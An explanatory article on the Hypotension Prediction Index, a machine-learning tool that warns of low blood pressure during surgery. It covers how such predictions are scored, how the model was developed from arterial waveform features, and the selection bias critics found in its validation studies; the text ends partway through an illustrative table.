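# The Hypotension Prediction Index: development, validation and use in anaesthesia

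## Blood pressure during surgery and how predictions of it are scored

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is commercial software that analyses the pressure wave in a patient's arteries and warns when blood pressure is likely to fall too low. It gives a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the estimated likelihood of hypotension (low blood pressure). Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart valves and patient monitors, built the index with machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration classified it in 2018, and the medical technology company BD now sells it. Hypotension is common during surgery, and anaesthetists usually treat it after it appears. The index is meant to give them a few minutes' notice so that they can act sooner and patients recover better.

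### Why pressure falls, and how clinicians measure it

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow. General anaesthesia interferes with both. Anaesthetic drugs widen the small arteries, which lowers resistance, and anaesthetists have traditionally attributed most of the fall in pressure to this. *Vasoconstriction with phenylephrine increases cardiac output in preload dependent patients* (2024) lists further causes: a weaker heartbeat, a slower heartbeat, and widened veins that hold blood back, leaving the heart less to pump. Blood loss during surgery can lower the pressure further.

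Some of these falls are easy to foresee without software. Bergholz, Greiwe and colleagues (2023) report in *Continuous Blood Pressure Monitoring in Patients Having Surgery* that about a third of all hypotension around surgery occurs between the first anaesthetic drugs and the first incision. They call it "scheduled hypotension" because it follows the drugs so reliably. A fall caused by a sudden bleed two hours later is harder to foresee.

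Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over one heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A familiar reading such as 120/80 gives the highest and lowest pressures during the beat. MAP is closer to the lower one, and a common estimate adds a third of the difference to the lower figure, giving about 93 mmHg in this example. MAP is the pressure at which blood enters most organs, and it changes little from one artery to the next. For both reasons, the German anaesthesia society's guidelines, *Intraoperative haemodynamic monitoring and management of adults having non-cardiac surgery* (Saugel, Annecke and colleagues, 2024), recommend that clinicians use MAP to guide blood pressure management during operations.

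According to *Intraoperative Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring and the Potential Pitfalls* (2021), 80 to 90 percent of surgical patients have their blood pressure measured only by an upper-arm cuff, which inflates at intervals and gives one reading each time. The German guidelines advise a reading every three minutes under general anaesthesia, but 49 percent of the 1,079 German anaesthesiologists surveyed in *Haemodynamic monitoring and management during non-cardiac surgery* (2025) reported five-minute intervals during surgery. Pressure can fall and recover between two readings. The cuff also tends to overstate low pressures, so it can miss a fall even when it inflates during one.

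An arterial line avoids both problems. It is a thin catheter in an artery, usually at the wrist, that sends the pressure of every heartbeat to the monitor. Clinicians treat it as the reference method. Serious harm from the catheter, such as major bleeding or loss of blood supply, is very rare. In a trial of 306 patients that Bergholz and colleagues describe, arterial lines detected more than twice as much hypotension as arm cuffs.

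The finger cuff gives a continuous wave without a puncture. Infrared light measures the volume of blood in the finger, and a control system keeps adjusting the cuff's pressure to hold that volume constant, so the cuff's pressure follows the arterial wave. Studies differ on how closely the result matches an arterial line, and the method becomes unreliable when little blood reaches the fingers, as in shock or under high doses of drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Of 615 respondents in *Haemodynamic monitoring and management in patients having noncardiac surgery* (2023), a European survey, 94 percent had arterial lines available and 15 percent had finger cuffs. The index needs an arterial line or a finger cuff because it works from a continuous wave, which an ordinary arm cuff cannot supply.

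### What counts as hypotension

Studies of the index usually count hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. Other fields have used very different definitions. The 2009 PhysioNet Challenge, a contest that helped to popularise hypotension prediction, asked entrants to forecast a MAP below 60 mmHg for at least 27 minutes out of 30. Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025), who describe the contest in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, suspect that the one-minute rule is too lenient because a brief dip on its own is typically harmless. Guidelines also differ on the threshold. The German guideline advises keeping MAP above 65 mmHg, while Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management*, settled on at least 60 mmHg for patients at risk.

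Patients whose MAP drops below roughly 60 to 70 mmHg during surgery more often have acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and damage to the heart muscle, and the association is stronger when pressure falls further or stays low for longer. Researchers disagree about whether low pressure causes these injuries or is just more common in patients who were already likely to suffer them.

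The choice of device also affects the definition of hypotension. If a study uses a finger cuff both to predict hypotension and to determine whether it followed, the cuff's errors affect both the prediction and the outcome it is checked against. Mukkamala and colleagues say this is why predictions from finger cuffs have looked as reliable as those from arterial lines, even though the cuffs measure pressure less accurately. They recommend using an arterial line to determine whether hypotension occurred, whichever device made the prediction.

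Counting episodes treats a shallow dip and a deep one alike, so many trials report the time-weighted average instead. The calculation takes the depth of the fall below 65 mmHg, multiplies it by the minutes spent there, and divides by the total monitoring time:

time-weighted average = (depth below 65 mmHg × minutes below 65 mmHg) ÷ total minutes

If a patient's MAP stays at 60 mmHg for 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation, the depth below 65 mmHg is 5 mmHg, the area is 5 × 10 = 50 mmHg-minutes, and the time-weighted average is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 mmHg. The protocol of an early trial of the index, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, gives the example of a MAP of 50 mmHg for 5 minutes in a two-hour operation. The area is then 15 × 5 = 75 mmHg-minutes, and the time-weighted average is 75 ÷ 120, or about 0.63 mmHg.

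With a threshold of 65 mmHg, two minutes at 40 mmHg and ten minutes at 60 mmHg both give an area of 50 mmHg-minutes, although the POQI panel thinks that harm comes mostly from brief periods of very low pressure. Trials also calculate the area differently. *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury* (2022), a pilot trial, multiplied the greatest depth below the threshold by the total time below it. If pressure falls steadily from 65 to 60 mmHg and back over ten minutes, this gives 50 mmHg-minutes, twice the true area.

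Better monitoring can lower the time-weighted average without any prediction. In a trial of 316 patients by Bergholz and colleagues, every patient wore a finger cuff, but only half of the anaesthetists could see its readings. The median time-weighted average was 0.05 mmHg when they could see the readings and 0.11 mmHg when they had to rely on the arm cuff. A trial that compared the index plus continuous monitoring with an arm cuff alone would therefore mix two effects, and the benefit of continuous monitoring could be mistaken for a benefit of prediction.

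### Treatments and the cost of a false alarm

The right treatment depends on why the pressure fell. Patients who have lost blood or are short of fluid need fluid through a vein. Anaesthetists give vasopressors, drugs such as phenylephrine and norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels, when the vessels have widened. A weakly pumping heart needs an inotrope, a drug such as dobutamine that strengthens the beat, and a slow heart may need atropine to speed it up. The POQI panel voted unanimously to match the treatment to the presumed cause. If an alarm predicts only that pressure will fall, the anaesthetist still has to work out why.

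Each treatment can also do harm, which matters most when the patient did not need treatment. Surplus fluid leaks into the tissues and overloads the circulation. *Fluids in sepsis* (2026) describes substantial evidence of such harm, though in patients with severe infection, who differ from most surgical patients. Too much vasopressor can raise pressure enough to increase the risk of bleeding and organ failure, a hazard that *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) lists in its analysis of another treatment-advising program. Phenylephrine may also reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps, because it narrows the vessels the heart pumps against, although it can have the opposite effect in patients whose hearts are underfilled. Inotropes can make the heart race, which increases its oxygen use and leaves less time between beats for blood to reach the heart muscle.

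A false alarm need not lead to any of this, because the anaesthetist can respond by watching the patient more closely. But if the index is meant to prompt earlier treatment, some patients will be treated for a fall in blood pressure that would not have happened, and their number depends on how often the alarms are right.

### Scoring a prediction

Hypothetical software makes 1,000 predictions, each either an alarm or no alarm, and someone later checks whether hypotension followed each one. The table gives the counts when hypotension follows 200 of the predictions and when it follows only 50.

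| | Hypotension follows 200 in 1,000 | Hypotension follows 50 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then hypotension | 160 | 40 |
| No alarm, then hypotension | 40 | 10 |
| Alarm, no hypotension | 160 | 190 |
| No alarm, no hypotension | 640 | 760 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |

Sensitivity is the share of hypotensive events that the software predicted, 160 out of 200 in the first column. Specificity is the share of non-events for which it gave no alarm, 640 out of 800. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that were followed by hypotension, which in the first column is 160 out of 320, or half.

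The software in the second column is exactly as good at recognising events and non-events, yet five of every six alarms are false. Only the frequency of hypotension has changed. With *p* for the share of predictions that hypotension follows, the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

When *p* is small, non-events vastly outnumber events, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To bring the share of correct alarms in the second column back to half without losing sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80 to about 96 percent.

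The second column is closer to real surgery. Mukkamala and colleagues work through the example of a three-hour operation in which the software makes a prediction every five minutes and the patient has two five-minute spells of low pressure. With two events in 36 predictions, and sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, about four alarms in five would be false. Researchers can measure the actual positive predictive value only if they include all the uneventful stretches of the operation. If they instead pick a convenient number of non-events to compare with the events, they set *p* themselves, and an anaesthetist can infer little from the result about whether the next alarm will be true.

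Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more events but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen moment that preceded hypotension a higher score than a randomly chosen moment that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

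The AUC compares events with non-events pair by pair, so it does not depend on how rare the events are. A method can therefore have a high AUC but a poor positive predictive value. Mukkamala and colleagues estimate that published methods for predicting hypotension, including the index, average roughly 0.85 for the AUC and 25 percent for the positive predictive value.

They also tried to estimate how such error rates would affect patients. In their example, 1,000 people have non-cardiac surgery, of whom 200 would develop sustained hypotension and 70 would suffer organ injury under standard care. If the software made one prediction per patient, with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, about 20 people would avoid injury, but 150 who would have had neither hypotension nor injury would also be treated. The 150 is a minimum because real software keeps making predictions throughout the operation.

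The figure of 20 looks too high because it assumes that treating a correctly predicted fall in blood pressure always prevents injury. In the same data, 9.6 percent of patients with hypotension suffered injury, but so did 6.4 percent of those without it. If treatment only lowered the first rate to the second, even perfect prediction would prevent injury in about six people in 1,000.

The case for the index therefore depends on whether it predicts hypotension, whether it does so better than the concurrent MAP (the pressure on the monitor at the moment of prediction), and whether patients do better when clinicians act on it. Studies that compare the index with subsequent blood pressure can answer the first question, provided they choose their cases fairly. To answer the second, studies must also score the concurrent MAP on the same patients. MAP alone shows that a patient at 67 mmHg is nearer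 to hypotension than one at 90 mmHg, so a high AUC for the index means little without that comparison. The third question requires trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without the index and count kidney injuries, heart damage and deaths as well as minutes below 65 mmHg.

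## How the index was developed and what it shows the clinician

Edwards Lifesciences built the index on the idea that the shape of the pressure wave changes before the mean arterial pressure (MAP) does. If the heart's output falls while the resistance of the vessels rises, MAP barely moves. When a patient slowly loses blood, the heart pumps less with each beat, but it beats faster and the small arteries tighten. The monitor may keep showing a MAP of 80 mmHg until these responses fail, even though the shape of the wave has already changed.

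*Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive continuous arterial pressure waveforms (ClearSight)*, a study of cancer surgery, cites research suggesting that such traces precede most hypotensive events. The idea suits gradual falls in pressure better than sudden ones, because the waveform cannot show the effect of a drug the anaesthetist has not yet injected or a vessel the surgeon has not yet cut.

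Early versions were called the hypotension probability indicator. *Predicting hypotension in intensive care unit patients* (Jian, Buddi and colleagues, 2016) described a model trained on a database of 3,000 patients. In *Prediction of hypotension in porcine model*, Hatib, Jian and Scheeren (2017) tested the indicator on five pigs by bleeding them or giving them a vasodilator. It predicted all 12 hypotensive episodes five minutes ahead with no false alarms, but 12 episodes in five animals are too few to show much about surgical patients.

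Hatib, Jian and colleagues (2018) reported the main development study in *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis*. They trained the model on 1,334 patient records containing 545,959 minutes of arterial waveform and 25,461 episodes of hypotension. They tested it externally on 204 surgical patients from a university hospital, with 33,236 minutes of waveform and 1,923 episodes. Five of the eight authors worked for Edwards, which also funded the study.

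The patients used for training and internal testing differed from those in the external set. About 60 percent of the first group were in intensive care, according to *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension*. The training records averaged almost seven hours each, compared with less than three in the external set. They also averaged 19 hypotensive episodes per patient. Episodes in one patient tend to resemble each other, so the 25,461 episodes carry less information than they would if each came from a different person.

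### From a pressure wave to 23 features

A feature is any number that software can calculate from the arterial pressure wave. Pressure rises steeply as the heart ejects blood, peaks, dips briefly when the aortic valve closes, and then declines until the next beat. Each part of the wave has a height, a duration, a slope and an area, and software can also track how these change over time. Hatib and colleagues calculated 3,022 features for every heartbeat.

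The developers then combined features with one another. Edwards Lifesciences' patent *Predictive weighting of hypotension profiling parameters* lists vital signs, changes in vital signs and combinations as possible inputs to a risk score. Combinations help because Edwards chose a type of model that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose a weak heartbeat is dangerous only when the blood vessels are already relaxed. A weighted sum of heartbeat strength and vessel tone cannot capture that condition, but a product or ratio of the two can, if the developers supply it as a separate feature.

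Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, give the number of combined features as 2,603,125. Pairing all 3,022 features would have produced 4,564,731, so Hatib and colleagues must have followed another rule. They may have combined measurements in threes, raising each to one of five powers. There are 20,825 ways to pick three measurements out of 51, and the powers give 125 versions of each trio, for a total of exactly 2,603,125. The match does not prove that they used this method, but it shows how a few dozen measurements can generate millions of candidate features.

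Jercich reported in *Hypotension can be fatal, but machine learning can detect it early* that Feras Hatib, who led the algorithm work at Edwards, named sequential feature selection as one of the methods for narrowing down the features. In its most common form, this method starts with no features and adds the one that improves the predictions most. It then adds the feature that most improves on the first, and continues until further additions help little. Hatib and colleagues ended with 23 features.

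With 2.6 million candidate features and 1,334 patients, some features will match the training data by chance and fail on new patients, so the external test matters more than the internal one.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), several of whom are Edwards employees, report in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* that all 23 surviving features are combinations. They add that no single feature dominates and that MAP, systolic pressure and diastolic pressure are not "direct features" of the model. That wording still allows any of the three to be part of a combination.

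The model itself is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₂₃*x*₂₃

Here *x*₁ to *x*₂₃ are the features, *b*₁ to *b*₂₃ are their weights, and *b*₀ is a constant. The sum can be any number, positive or negative, so a second step converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

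*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a sum of 1 73 percent, and a sum of 2 88 percent. Training finds the weights that give high probabilities to the moments before hypotension and low ones to the rest. The constant *b*₀ reflects how common hypotension was among the training samples, so a result of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance only where hypotension is about as common as it was in those samples.

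The index runs from 0 to 100, but the finished product does more than apply this formula. The FDA's 2018 summary, reproduced in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software* (2018) by the medical-software firm Innolitics, states that no single equation defines the index. For some features, the software also establishes a base value from the patient's first ten minutes of monitoring and compares later readings with it. Edwards warns that performance may differ during those ten minutes. If monitoring starts as anaesthesia begins, those minutes fall in the period when hypotension is especially common.

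### How the developers chose events and non-events

Hatib and colleagues trained and tested the model on moments that led to hypotension and moments that did not. They used a backward analysis, finding the outcomes first and then looking back at the wave before them.

An event began when MAP fell below 65 mmHg and every reading stayed below that level for at least one minute. The samples for that event were the waves recorded 5, 10 and 15 minutes earlier. For an event that began at 10:30, the samples came from 10:25, 10:20 and 10:15. MAP could have any value at those times.

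A non-event was a continuous 30-minute stretch in which every MAP reading was above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotensive event. Each stretch provided one sample, from its midpoint. For example, if MAP stayed above 75 mmHg from 11:30 to 12:00, with no hypotension between 11:10 and 12:20, the sample came from 11:45. Davies and colleagues later explained that taking one sample per stretch avoided filling the data with near-identical samples.

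These rules excluded MAPs between 65 and 75 mmHg when defining outcomes, so half an hour with a MAP around 70 mmHg counted as neither an event nor a non-event. Davies and colleagues defend the gap by arguing that it covers the range where studies most often place the threshold for harm to the kidneys and heart. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the rules bias the results in the index's favour.

### The reported accuracy

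The abstract of the 2018 paper gives the following results:

| Time before hypotension | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 92% | 0.97 |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 15 minutes | 88% | 87% | 0.95 |

The abstract does not identify which patients these figures describe. They almost certainly come from the internal validation, which tested the model on the developers' own collection of records. The Edwards Lifesciences website attributes the 10-minute results to an internal validation of 350 patient records. However, in *Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk* (2021), NICE, which advises the health service in England, presents the figures as results from the 204 external patients.

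The external results were somewhat lower. Enevoldsen and Vistisen give an external AUC of 0.95 at five minutes, compared with 0.97 in the abstract. HealthExec's news report *Algorithm predicts low blood pressure during surgery with 84% accuracy* gives success rates of 87 percent at five minutes and 84 percent at both 10 and 15 minutes, which are probably the external sensitivities. If so, sensitivity was only about four or five percentage points lower in new patients, although the developers chose events and non-events by the same rules in both groups.

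The documents that Edwards sent to the FDA report weaker results for what appears to be the same external set, again with 204 patients and 1,923 events. The AUC was 0.88. At a threshold of 85, where the commercial device sounds its alarm, specificity was 99.4 percent but sensitivity was only 65.8 percent, so the index missed 658 events.

Part of the gap in sensitivity comes from the threshold. Hatib and colleagues reported nearly equal sensitivity and specificity, which suggests that they chose thresholds to balance the two. One threshold they reported results for was 39, far below 85, and the higher threshold misses more events.

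The threshold cannot explain the lower AUC, because the AUC covers every threshold. Edwards seems to have selected the non-events differently. The FDA summary reports 3,731 non-events. If each were a separate 30-minute stretch, they would total about 112,000 minutes, more than three times the length of all the external recordings, so either the stretches overlapped or Edwards used another rule. The FDA summary also gives a single result for the whole 15 minutes before hypotension, whereas the paper reports each interval separately.

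Hatib and colleagues compared the index with the recent change in MAP, such as the difference between the current reading and one taken three minutes earlier. They did not report how well the MAP itself predicted hypotension. Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), in *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care*, consider the change in MAP a poor comparator because it does not account for the starting pressure. A fall from 100 to 90 mmHg leaves the patient well above the hypotensive range, while a fall from 80 to 70 mmHg brings the patient close to it.

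Edwards was also working on simpler predictors at the time. In July 2017, the month Hatib and colleagues submitted their paper, two of them applied for a patent on predicting hypotension from parameters derived from MAP. *Mean arterial pressure (MAP) derived prediction of future hypotension* (Al Hatib and Jian, 2018) describes software that turns these parameters into a risk score and sounds an alarm when the score is high enough.

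### The number and the alarm

The original product consists of software on an Edwards monitor and a sensor that attaches to an arterial line at the wrist. Edwards later added a version for its finger cuff. Staff enter the patient's age, sex, height and weight, and the monitor then shows a new index value every 20 seconds.

When the index is 85 or below, the monitor shows it in white and sounds no alarm. Above 85, the number flashes red and a high-priority alarm sounds. If the next update is also above 85, a warning window appears that the clinician must acknowledge. The window appears immediately if the index reaches 100. Clinicians who display the index only in the monitor's information bar get the window but not the earlier alarm.

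In its instructions, Edwards says that a value of 100 means the patient is already hypotensive, so this value probably comes from a separate rule and not from the regression. Edwards also warns that a low value does not rule out hypotension in the next 5 to 15 minutes, whatever the MAP.

The rows below, selected from a table in the FDA summary, show how often different index values preceded hypotension in 52 surgical patients and how long the hypotension took to begin.

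| Index | Followed by hypotension | Median time until hypotension | Range covering the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 14.2% | 8.0 minutes | 4.7–12.7 minutes |
| 30–34 | 22.5% | 9.0 minutes | 3.7–14.0 minutes |
| 50–54 | 43.4% | 7.7 minutes | 2.7–13.3 minutes |
| 70–74 | 67.2% | 5.7 minutes | 2.0–11.7 minutes |
| 85–89 | 92.9% | 4.0 minutes | 1.7–10.3 minutes |
| 95–99 | 97.6% | 1.3 minutes | 0.3–8.0 minutes |

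In these patients, the index value roughly matched the percentage of times that hypotension followed. However, they had about 20 hypotensive events each, and the same values would probably precede hypotension less often in patients with more stable blood pressure.

Readings just above the alarm threshold came a median of four minutes before hypotension, and the highest readings little more than one minute before, although Edwards describes the index as predicting hypotension up to 15 minutes ahead. Waiting for a second reading takes another 20 seconds. Four minutes is enough to inject a vasopressor, but it leaves little time to work out why the pressure is falling.

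### The second screen

The index does not identify the cause of the expected fall, so Edwards supplies a second screen with other measurements calculated from the same wave. According to *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, this screen shows the MAP, the pulse rate, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat and per minute, and the resistance of the vessels. It also shows three measures meant to distinguish the main causes of low pressure: stroke volume variation, dP/dt and dynamic arterial elastance.

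Stroke volume variation helps to show whether the patient needs fluid. The stroke volume is the amount of blood that the heart pumps in one beat. When a ventilator pushes air into the lungs, it briefly changes how much blood returns to the heart, so the stroke volume rises and falls with each breath. The swing is larger when the heart is underfilled. The calculation divides the difference between the largest and smallest stroke volumes by their average:

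stroke volume variation = (largest − smallest) ÷ average

If the stroke volume swings between 70 and 80 millilitres, the variation is 10 ÷ 75, or about 13 percent. Clinicians often take values above roughly this level as a sign that fluid would increase the heart's output. The measure is unreliable in patients who breathe on their own or have an irregular heartbeat, because the swings then have other causes.

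The second measure, dP/dt, is the steepest rate at which arterial pressure rises during a beat, in mmHg per second. A strong contraction drives the pressure up quickly, so a low or falling value suggests a weak heart that may need an inotrope. But the sensor measures this at the wrist, far from the heart, and the rate also depends on how full the heart is and how stiff the vessels are. Edwards advises caution in patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

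Dynamic arterial elastance concerns the vessels. It divides the variation in pulse pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in a beat, by the variation in stroke volume:

dynamic arterial elastance = pulse pressure variation ÷ stroke volume variation

If pulse pressure varies by 9 percent and stroke volume by 15 percent, their ratio is 0.6. Changes in flow then have relatively little effect on pressure, which suggests that the vessels are relaxed. Fluid might increase the heart's output without restoring the pressure, so a vasopressor may work better. If pulse pressure varied by 18 percent instead, the ratio would be 1.2, and extra flow would be more likely to raise the pressure.

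The three measures therefore correspond roughly to treatment with fluid, inotropes and vasopressors, but they can indicate different treatments in the same patient. A patient who is bleeding may have a high stroke volume variation and a low dP/dt, because an underfilled heart raises the pressure more slowly even when its muscle is healthy. The anaesthetist still has to decide which problem came first.

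A blocked or badly levelled arterial line can also cause errors on both screens at once, because it distorts the wave on which the index and the three measures all depend. Edwards lists other sources of error, including electrical surgical instruments, a leaking aortic valve and extreme narrowing of the arteries in the arm. The FDA authorised the index only as additional information, on the condition that clinicians do not base treatment decisions on it alone.

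### What Edwards has not disclosed

Edwards has published the type of model, the number of features and the rules for choosing events, but it keeps the identity of the 23 features and their weights proprietary. Its patents offer only general guidance. *Predictive Risk Model Optimization* (Al Hatib and Jian, 2018), for instance, describes software for training such a model, but a patent can cover many versions of an invention and need not match the one on sale. Researchers who collect recordings from an Edwards monitor can test the index's predictions, but they cannot rebuild the index, remove a feature to see what it contributes, or check whether the features reflect the body's attempts to keep pressure up.

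Since 2023, clinicians have been able to change the index's threshold for hypotension from 65 mmHg to another value between 55 and 85 mmHg. FDA documents (2023) describe this as an addition that left the core algorithm unchanged. Hatib and colleagues trained that algorithm to recognise falls below 65 mmHg, and the public summary gives no formula for adapting its output to other thresholds.

The size of the training set is uncertain. Edwards told NICE that it had developed the algorithm with data from more than 59,000 hypotensive events and 144,000 non-hypotensive events. The 2018 paper reports 25,461 episodes in the training set and 1,923 in the external set. The total of 27,384 is less than half the 59,000 hypotensive events Edwards reported.

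The 59,000 figure may count samples rather than episodes, since each training episode could supply separate samples at 5, 10 and 15 minutes, for a total of up to 76,383. Edwards may also have trained the commercial version on more patients than the paper describes, since the 2016 version already drew on a database of 3,000. Retraining after the 2018 authorisation is less likely, because the FDA's 2023 documents describe the core algorithm as the same one. If the commercial version did have a larger training set, the model on hospital monitors may differ from the one in the 2018 paper.

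## The first validation studies and the selection bias found in them

After the 2018 development paper, eight studies tested the index on new patients. Most reported AUCs near or above 0.9 for predictions made shortly before hypotension. In 2022 two researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (a co-author of one of the eight studies), argued that most of these results were probably too high because of how the studies had chosen the moments they compared.

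### Testing backward and forward

Hatib and colleagues tested the index with a backward analysis, which starts from the outcomes. In a forward analysis, researchers go through the readings or alarms in order and check whether hypotension followed. This matches how anaesthetists use the index, because they see the alarm before they know the outcome.

Four of the studies took the pressure wave from a finger cuff. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms* (Maheshwari, Buddi and colleagues, 2020) calculated the index afterwards from an earlier trial's recordings, so no anaesthetist had acted on it. *Clinical performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict intra-operative hypotension* (Wijnberge, van der Ster and colleagues, 2021) studied general surgical patients at fairly low risk. *Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive continuous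 arterial pressure waveforms (ClearSight)*, by Luciano Frassanito's group, studied women having cancer surgery. Frassanito, Sonnino and colleagues (2022) then studied women having caesareans under spinal anaesthesia.

Three others used an arterial line. *Discrimination and calibration properties of the hypotension probability indicator* (Ranucci, Barile and colleagues, 2019) covered heart and major vascular surgery. *Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index During Cardiac Surgery* (Shin, Maler and colleagues, 2021) covered operations that needed a heart-lung machine, excluding the time patients spent on it. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* (van der Ven, Terwindt and colleagues, 2021) covered COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The eighth study, led by Simon Davies (2020) and later corrected by an erratum, was the only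 one that also tested concurrent MAP as a predictor.

| Study | Patients | Source of the wave | Analysis | AUC, or nearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranucci and colleagues | 23, heart and vascular surgery | Arterial line | Backward, any MAP before non-events | 0.77 at 5–7 minutes |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 305, non-cardiac surgery | Finger cuff | Backward, non-events above 75 mmHg | 0.93, 0.90 and 0.84 at 5, 10 and 15 minutes |
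| Frassanito and colleagues (2021) | 28, gynaecological cancer surgery | Finger cuff | Backward, non-events above 75 mmHg | Sensitivity and specificity above 80% |
| Shin and colleagues | 37, heart surgery | Arterial line | Backward, choice of non-events not stated | 0.90, 0.83 and 0.83 at 5, 10 and 15 minutes |
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 507, general surgery | Finger cuff | Both | Positive predictive value 80% (forward) |
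| van der Ven and colleagues | 41, intensive care | Arterial line | Forward | 0.95 |
| Frassanito and colleagues (2022) | 50, caesarean section | Finger cuff | Backward, choice of non-events not stated | 1.0 at 1 minute |

The perfect score in the caesarean study is less impressive than it looks, because MAP is usually already close to 65 mmHg one minute before it drops below that level. Anyone watching the monitor could predict the drop.

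Ranucci and colleagues had by far the lowest AUC, 0.768. Their sample was small, with only 77 hypotensive events, but their choice of non-events may better explain the result. They used index values from five to seven minutes before both events and non-events, whatever the MAP was at that time. The type of surgery does not explain the low AUC, since Shin and colleagues reported 0.90 in similar patients.

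They also found that the index overestimated the risk. At the alarm threshold of 85, sensitivity was 62 percent and specificity 78 percent. They suggested regarding values up to 85 as a "safe zone" and higher values as a warning, but not as a sufficient reason to treat. They considered hypotension very likely only above 98.

### How the forward studies counted alarms

Wijnberge et al. and van der Ven et al. divided their recordings into 20-minute windows. They started a new window at each alarm, defined as the index staying above the threshold for at least a minute, and counted the alarm as correct if a hypotensive event followed within that window. They counted each 20 minutes without an alarm as one non-event. At a threshold of 85, alarms were correct 80 percent of the time in Wijnberge's surgical patients and 64 percent of the time in van der Ven's intensive care patients.

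These percentages still depend on the method of counting. Van der Ven's patients spent a median of 3 percent of their time in hypotension, but hypotension occurred in about 30 percent of the scored windows. An alarm that sounded constantly would therefore have been right about 30 percent of the time, and 64 percent is roughly double that. The method also counts late alarms as fully correct, and the median warning time at a threshold of 85 was 4.1 minutes.

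In a forward analysis, a correct alarm looks false if an anaesthetist responds to it and the pressure never falls. Both groups therefore removed data in which MAP rose suddenly, assuming that someone had treated the patient. Maheshwari and colleagues checked a similar assumption against medical records. Of the patients whose MAP rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes, only 46 percent had received a vasopressor injection or a skin incision, which also raises pressure, in the previous five minutes. Some of the others may have received fluid or lighter anaesthesia, which the researchers could not confirm from the records. But if some recovered without treatment, removing such data also removed genuine false alarms.

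Maheshwari and colleagues and Shin and colleagues supplemented their backward analyses with forward estimates of the positive predictive value. They looked 15 minutes ahead from each reading above 85 and obtained 83 and 90 percent. Neither study's forward results fit its own count of hypotensive events:

- Maheshwari's group recorded 649 events. With a reading every 20 seconds, each event has at most 45 readings in the 15 minutes before it, for a total of 29,205. Their table of event rates lists 62,421 readings below 100 that preceded hypotension, more than twice as many.
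- In Shin's study, hypotension followed 90 percent of readings above 85 but also 63 percent of those below, so at least 63 percent of all readings must have preceded hypotension. The 253 events and roughly 8,660 minutes of monitoring allow for 55 percent at most, even if the time spent in hypotension counts too.

Both groups may have included dips shorter than a minute in these calculations. Until someone explains the mismatch, the figures of 83 and 90 percent are poor evidence of how often an alarm is right.

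### A curve that looked too good

Enevoldsen and Vistisen began with a graph in the 2018 development paper that plots the index's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate in the external patients, five minutes before hypotension. At one threshold on the curve, sensitivity is above 60 percent and specificity is about 100 percent, so the index would detect more than six in ten events with almost no false alarms.

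In the accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera and colleagues noted a similar point on the curve for 15 minutes, with a sensitivity of about 55 percent. They considered such certainty unlikely in an operating room, where bleeding, the surgeon's movements and anaesthetic drugs can change blood pressure.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the curve to the rules for choosing samples. Samples from before a hypotensive event could have any MAP, but non-event samples always had a MAP above 75 mmHg. Any sample with a MAP below 75 therefore came from before an event, so an alarm that sounded whenever MAP was below 75 could not be false in such data. Its sensitivity would equal the share of events in which MAP was already below 75 when the sample was taken.

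They compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the non-events. A model could then predict hypotension for every patient under 60 and always be right, even if age had nothing to do with blood pressure.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 moments during surgery, 100 precede hypotension. The software sounds an alarm whenever MAP is below 75 mmHg, which happens at 60 of these moments and at 200 of the other 900. The right-hand column shows the software's results after researchers delete the 200 moments when MAP was low but hypotension did not follow.

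| | All 1,000 moments | After deleting 200 non-events |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then hypotension | 60 | 60 |
| No alarm, then hypotension | 40 | 40 |
| Alarm, no hypotension | 200 | 0 |
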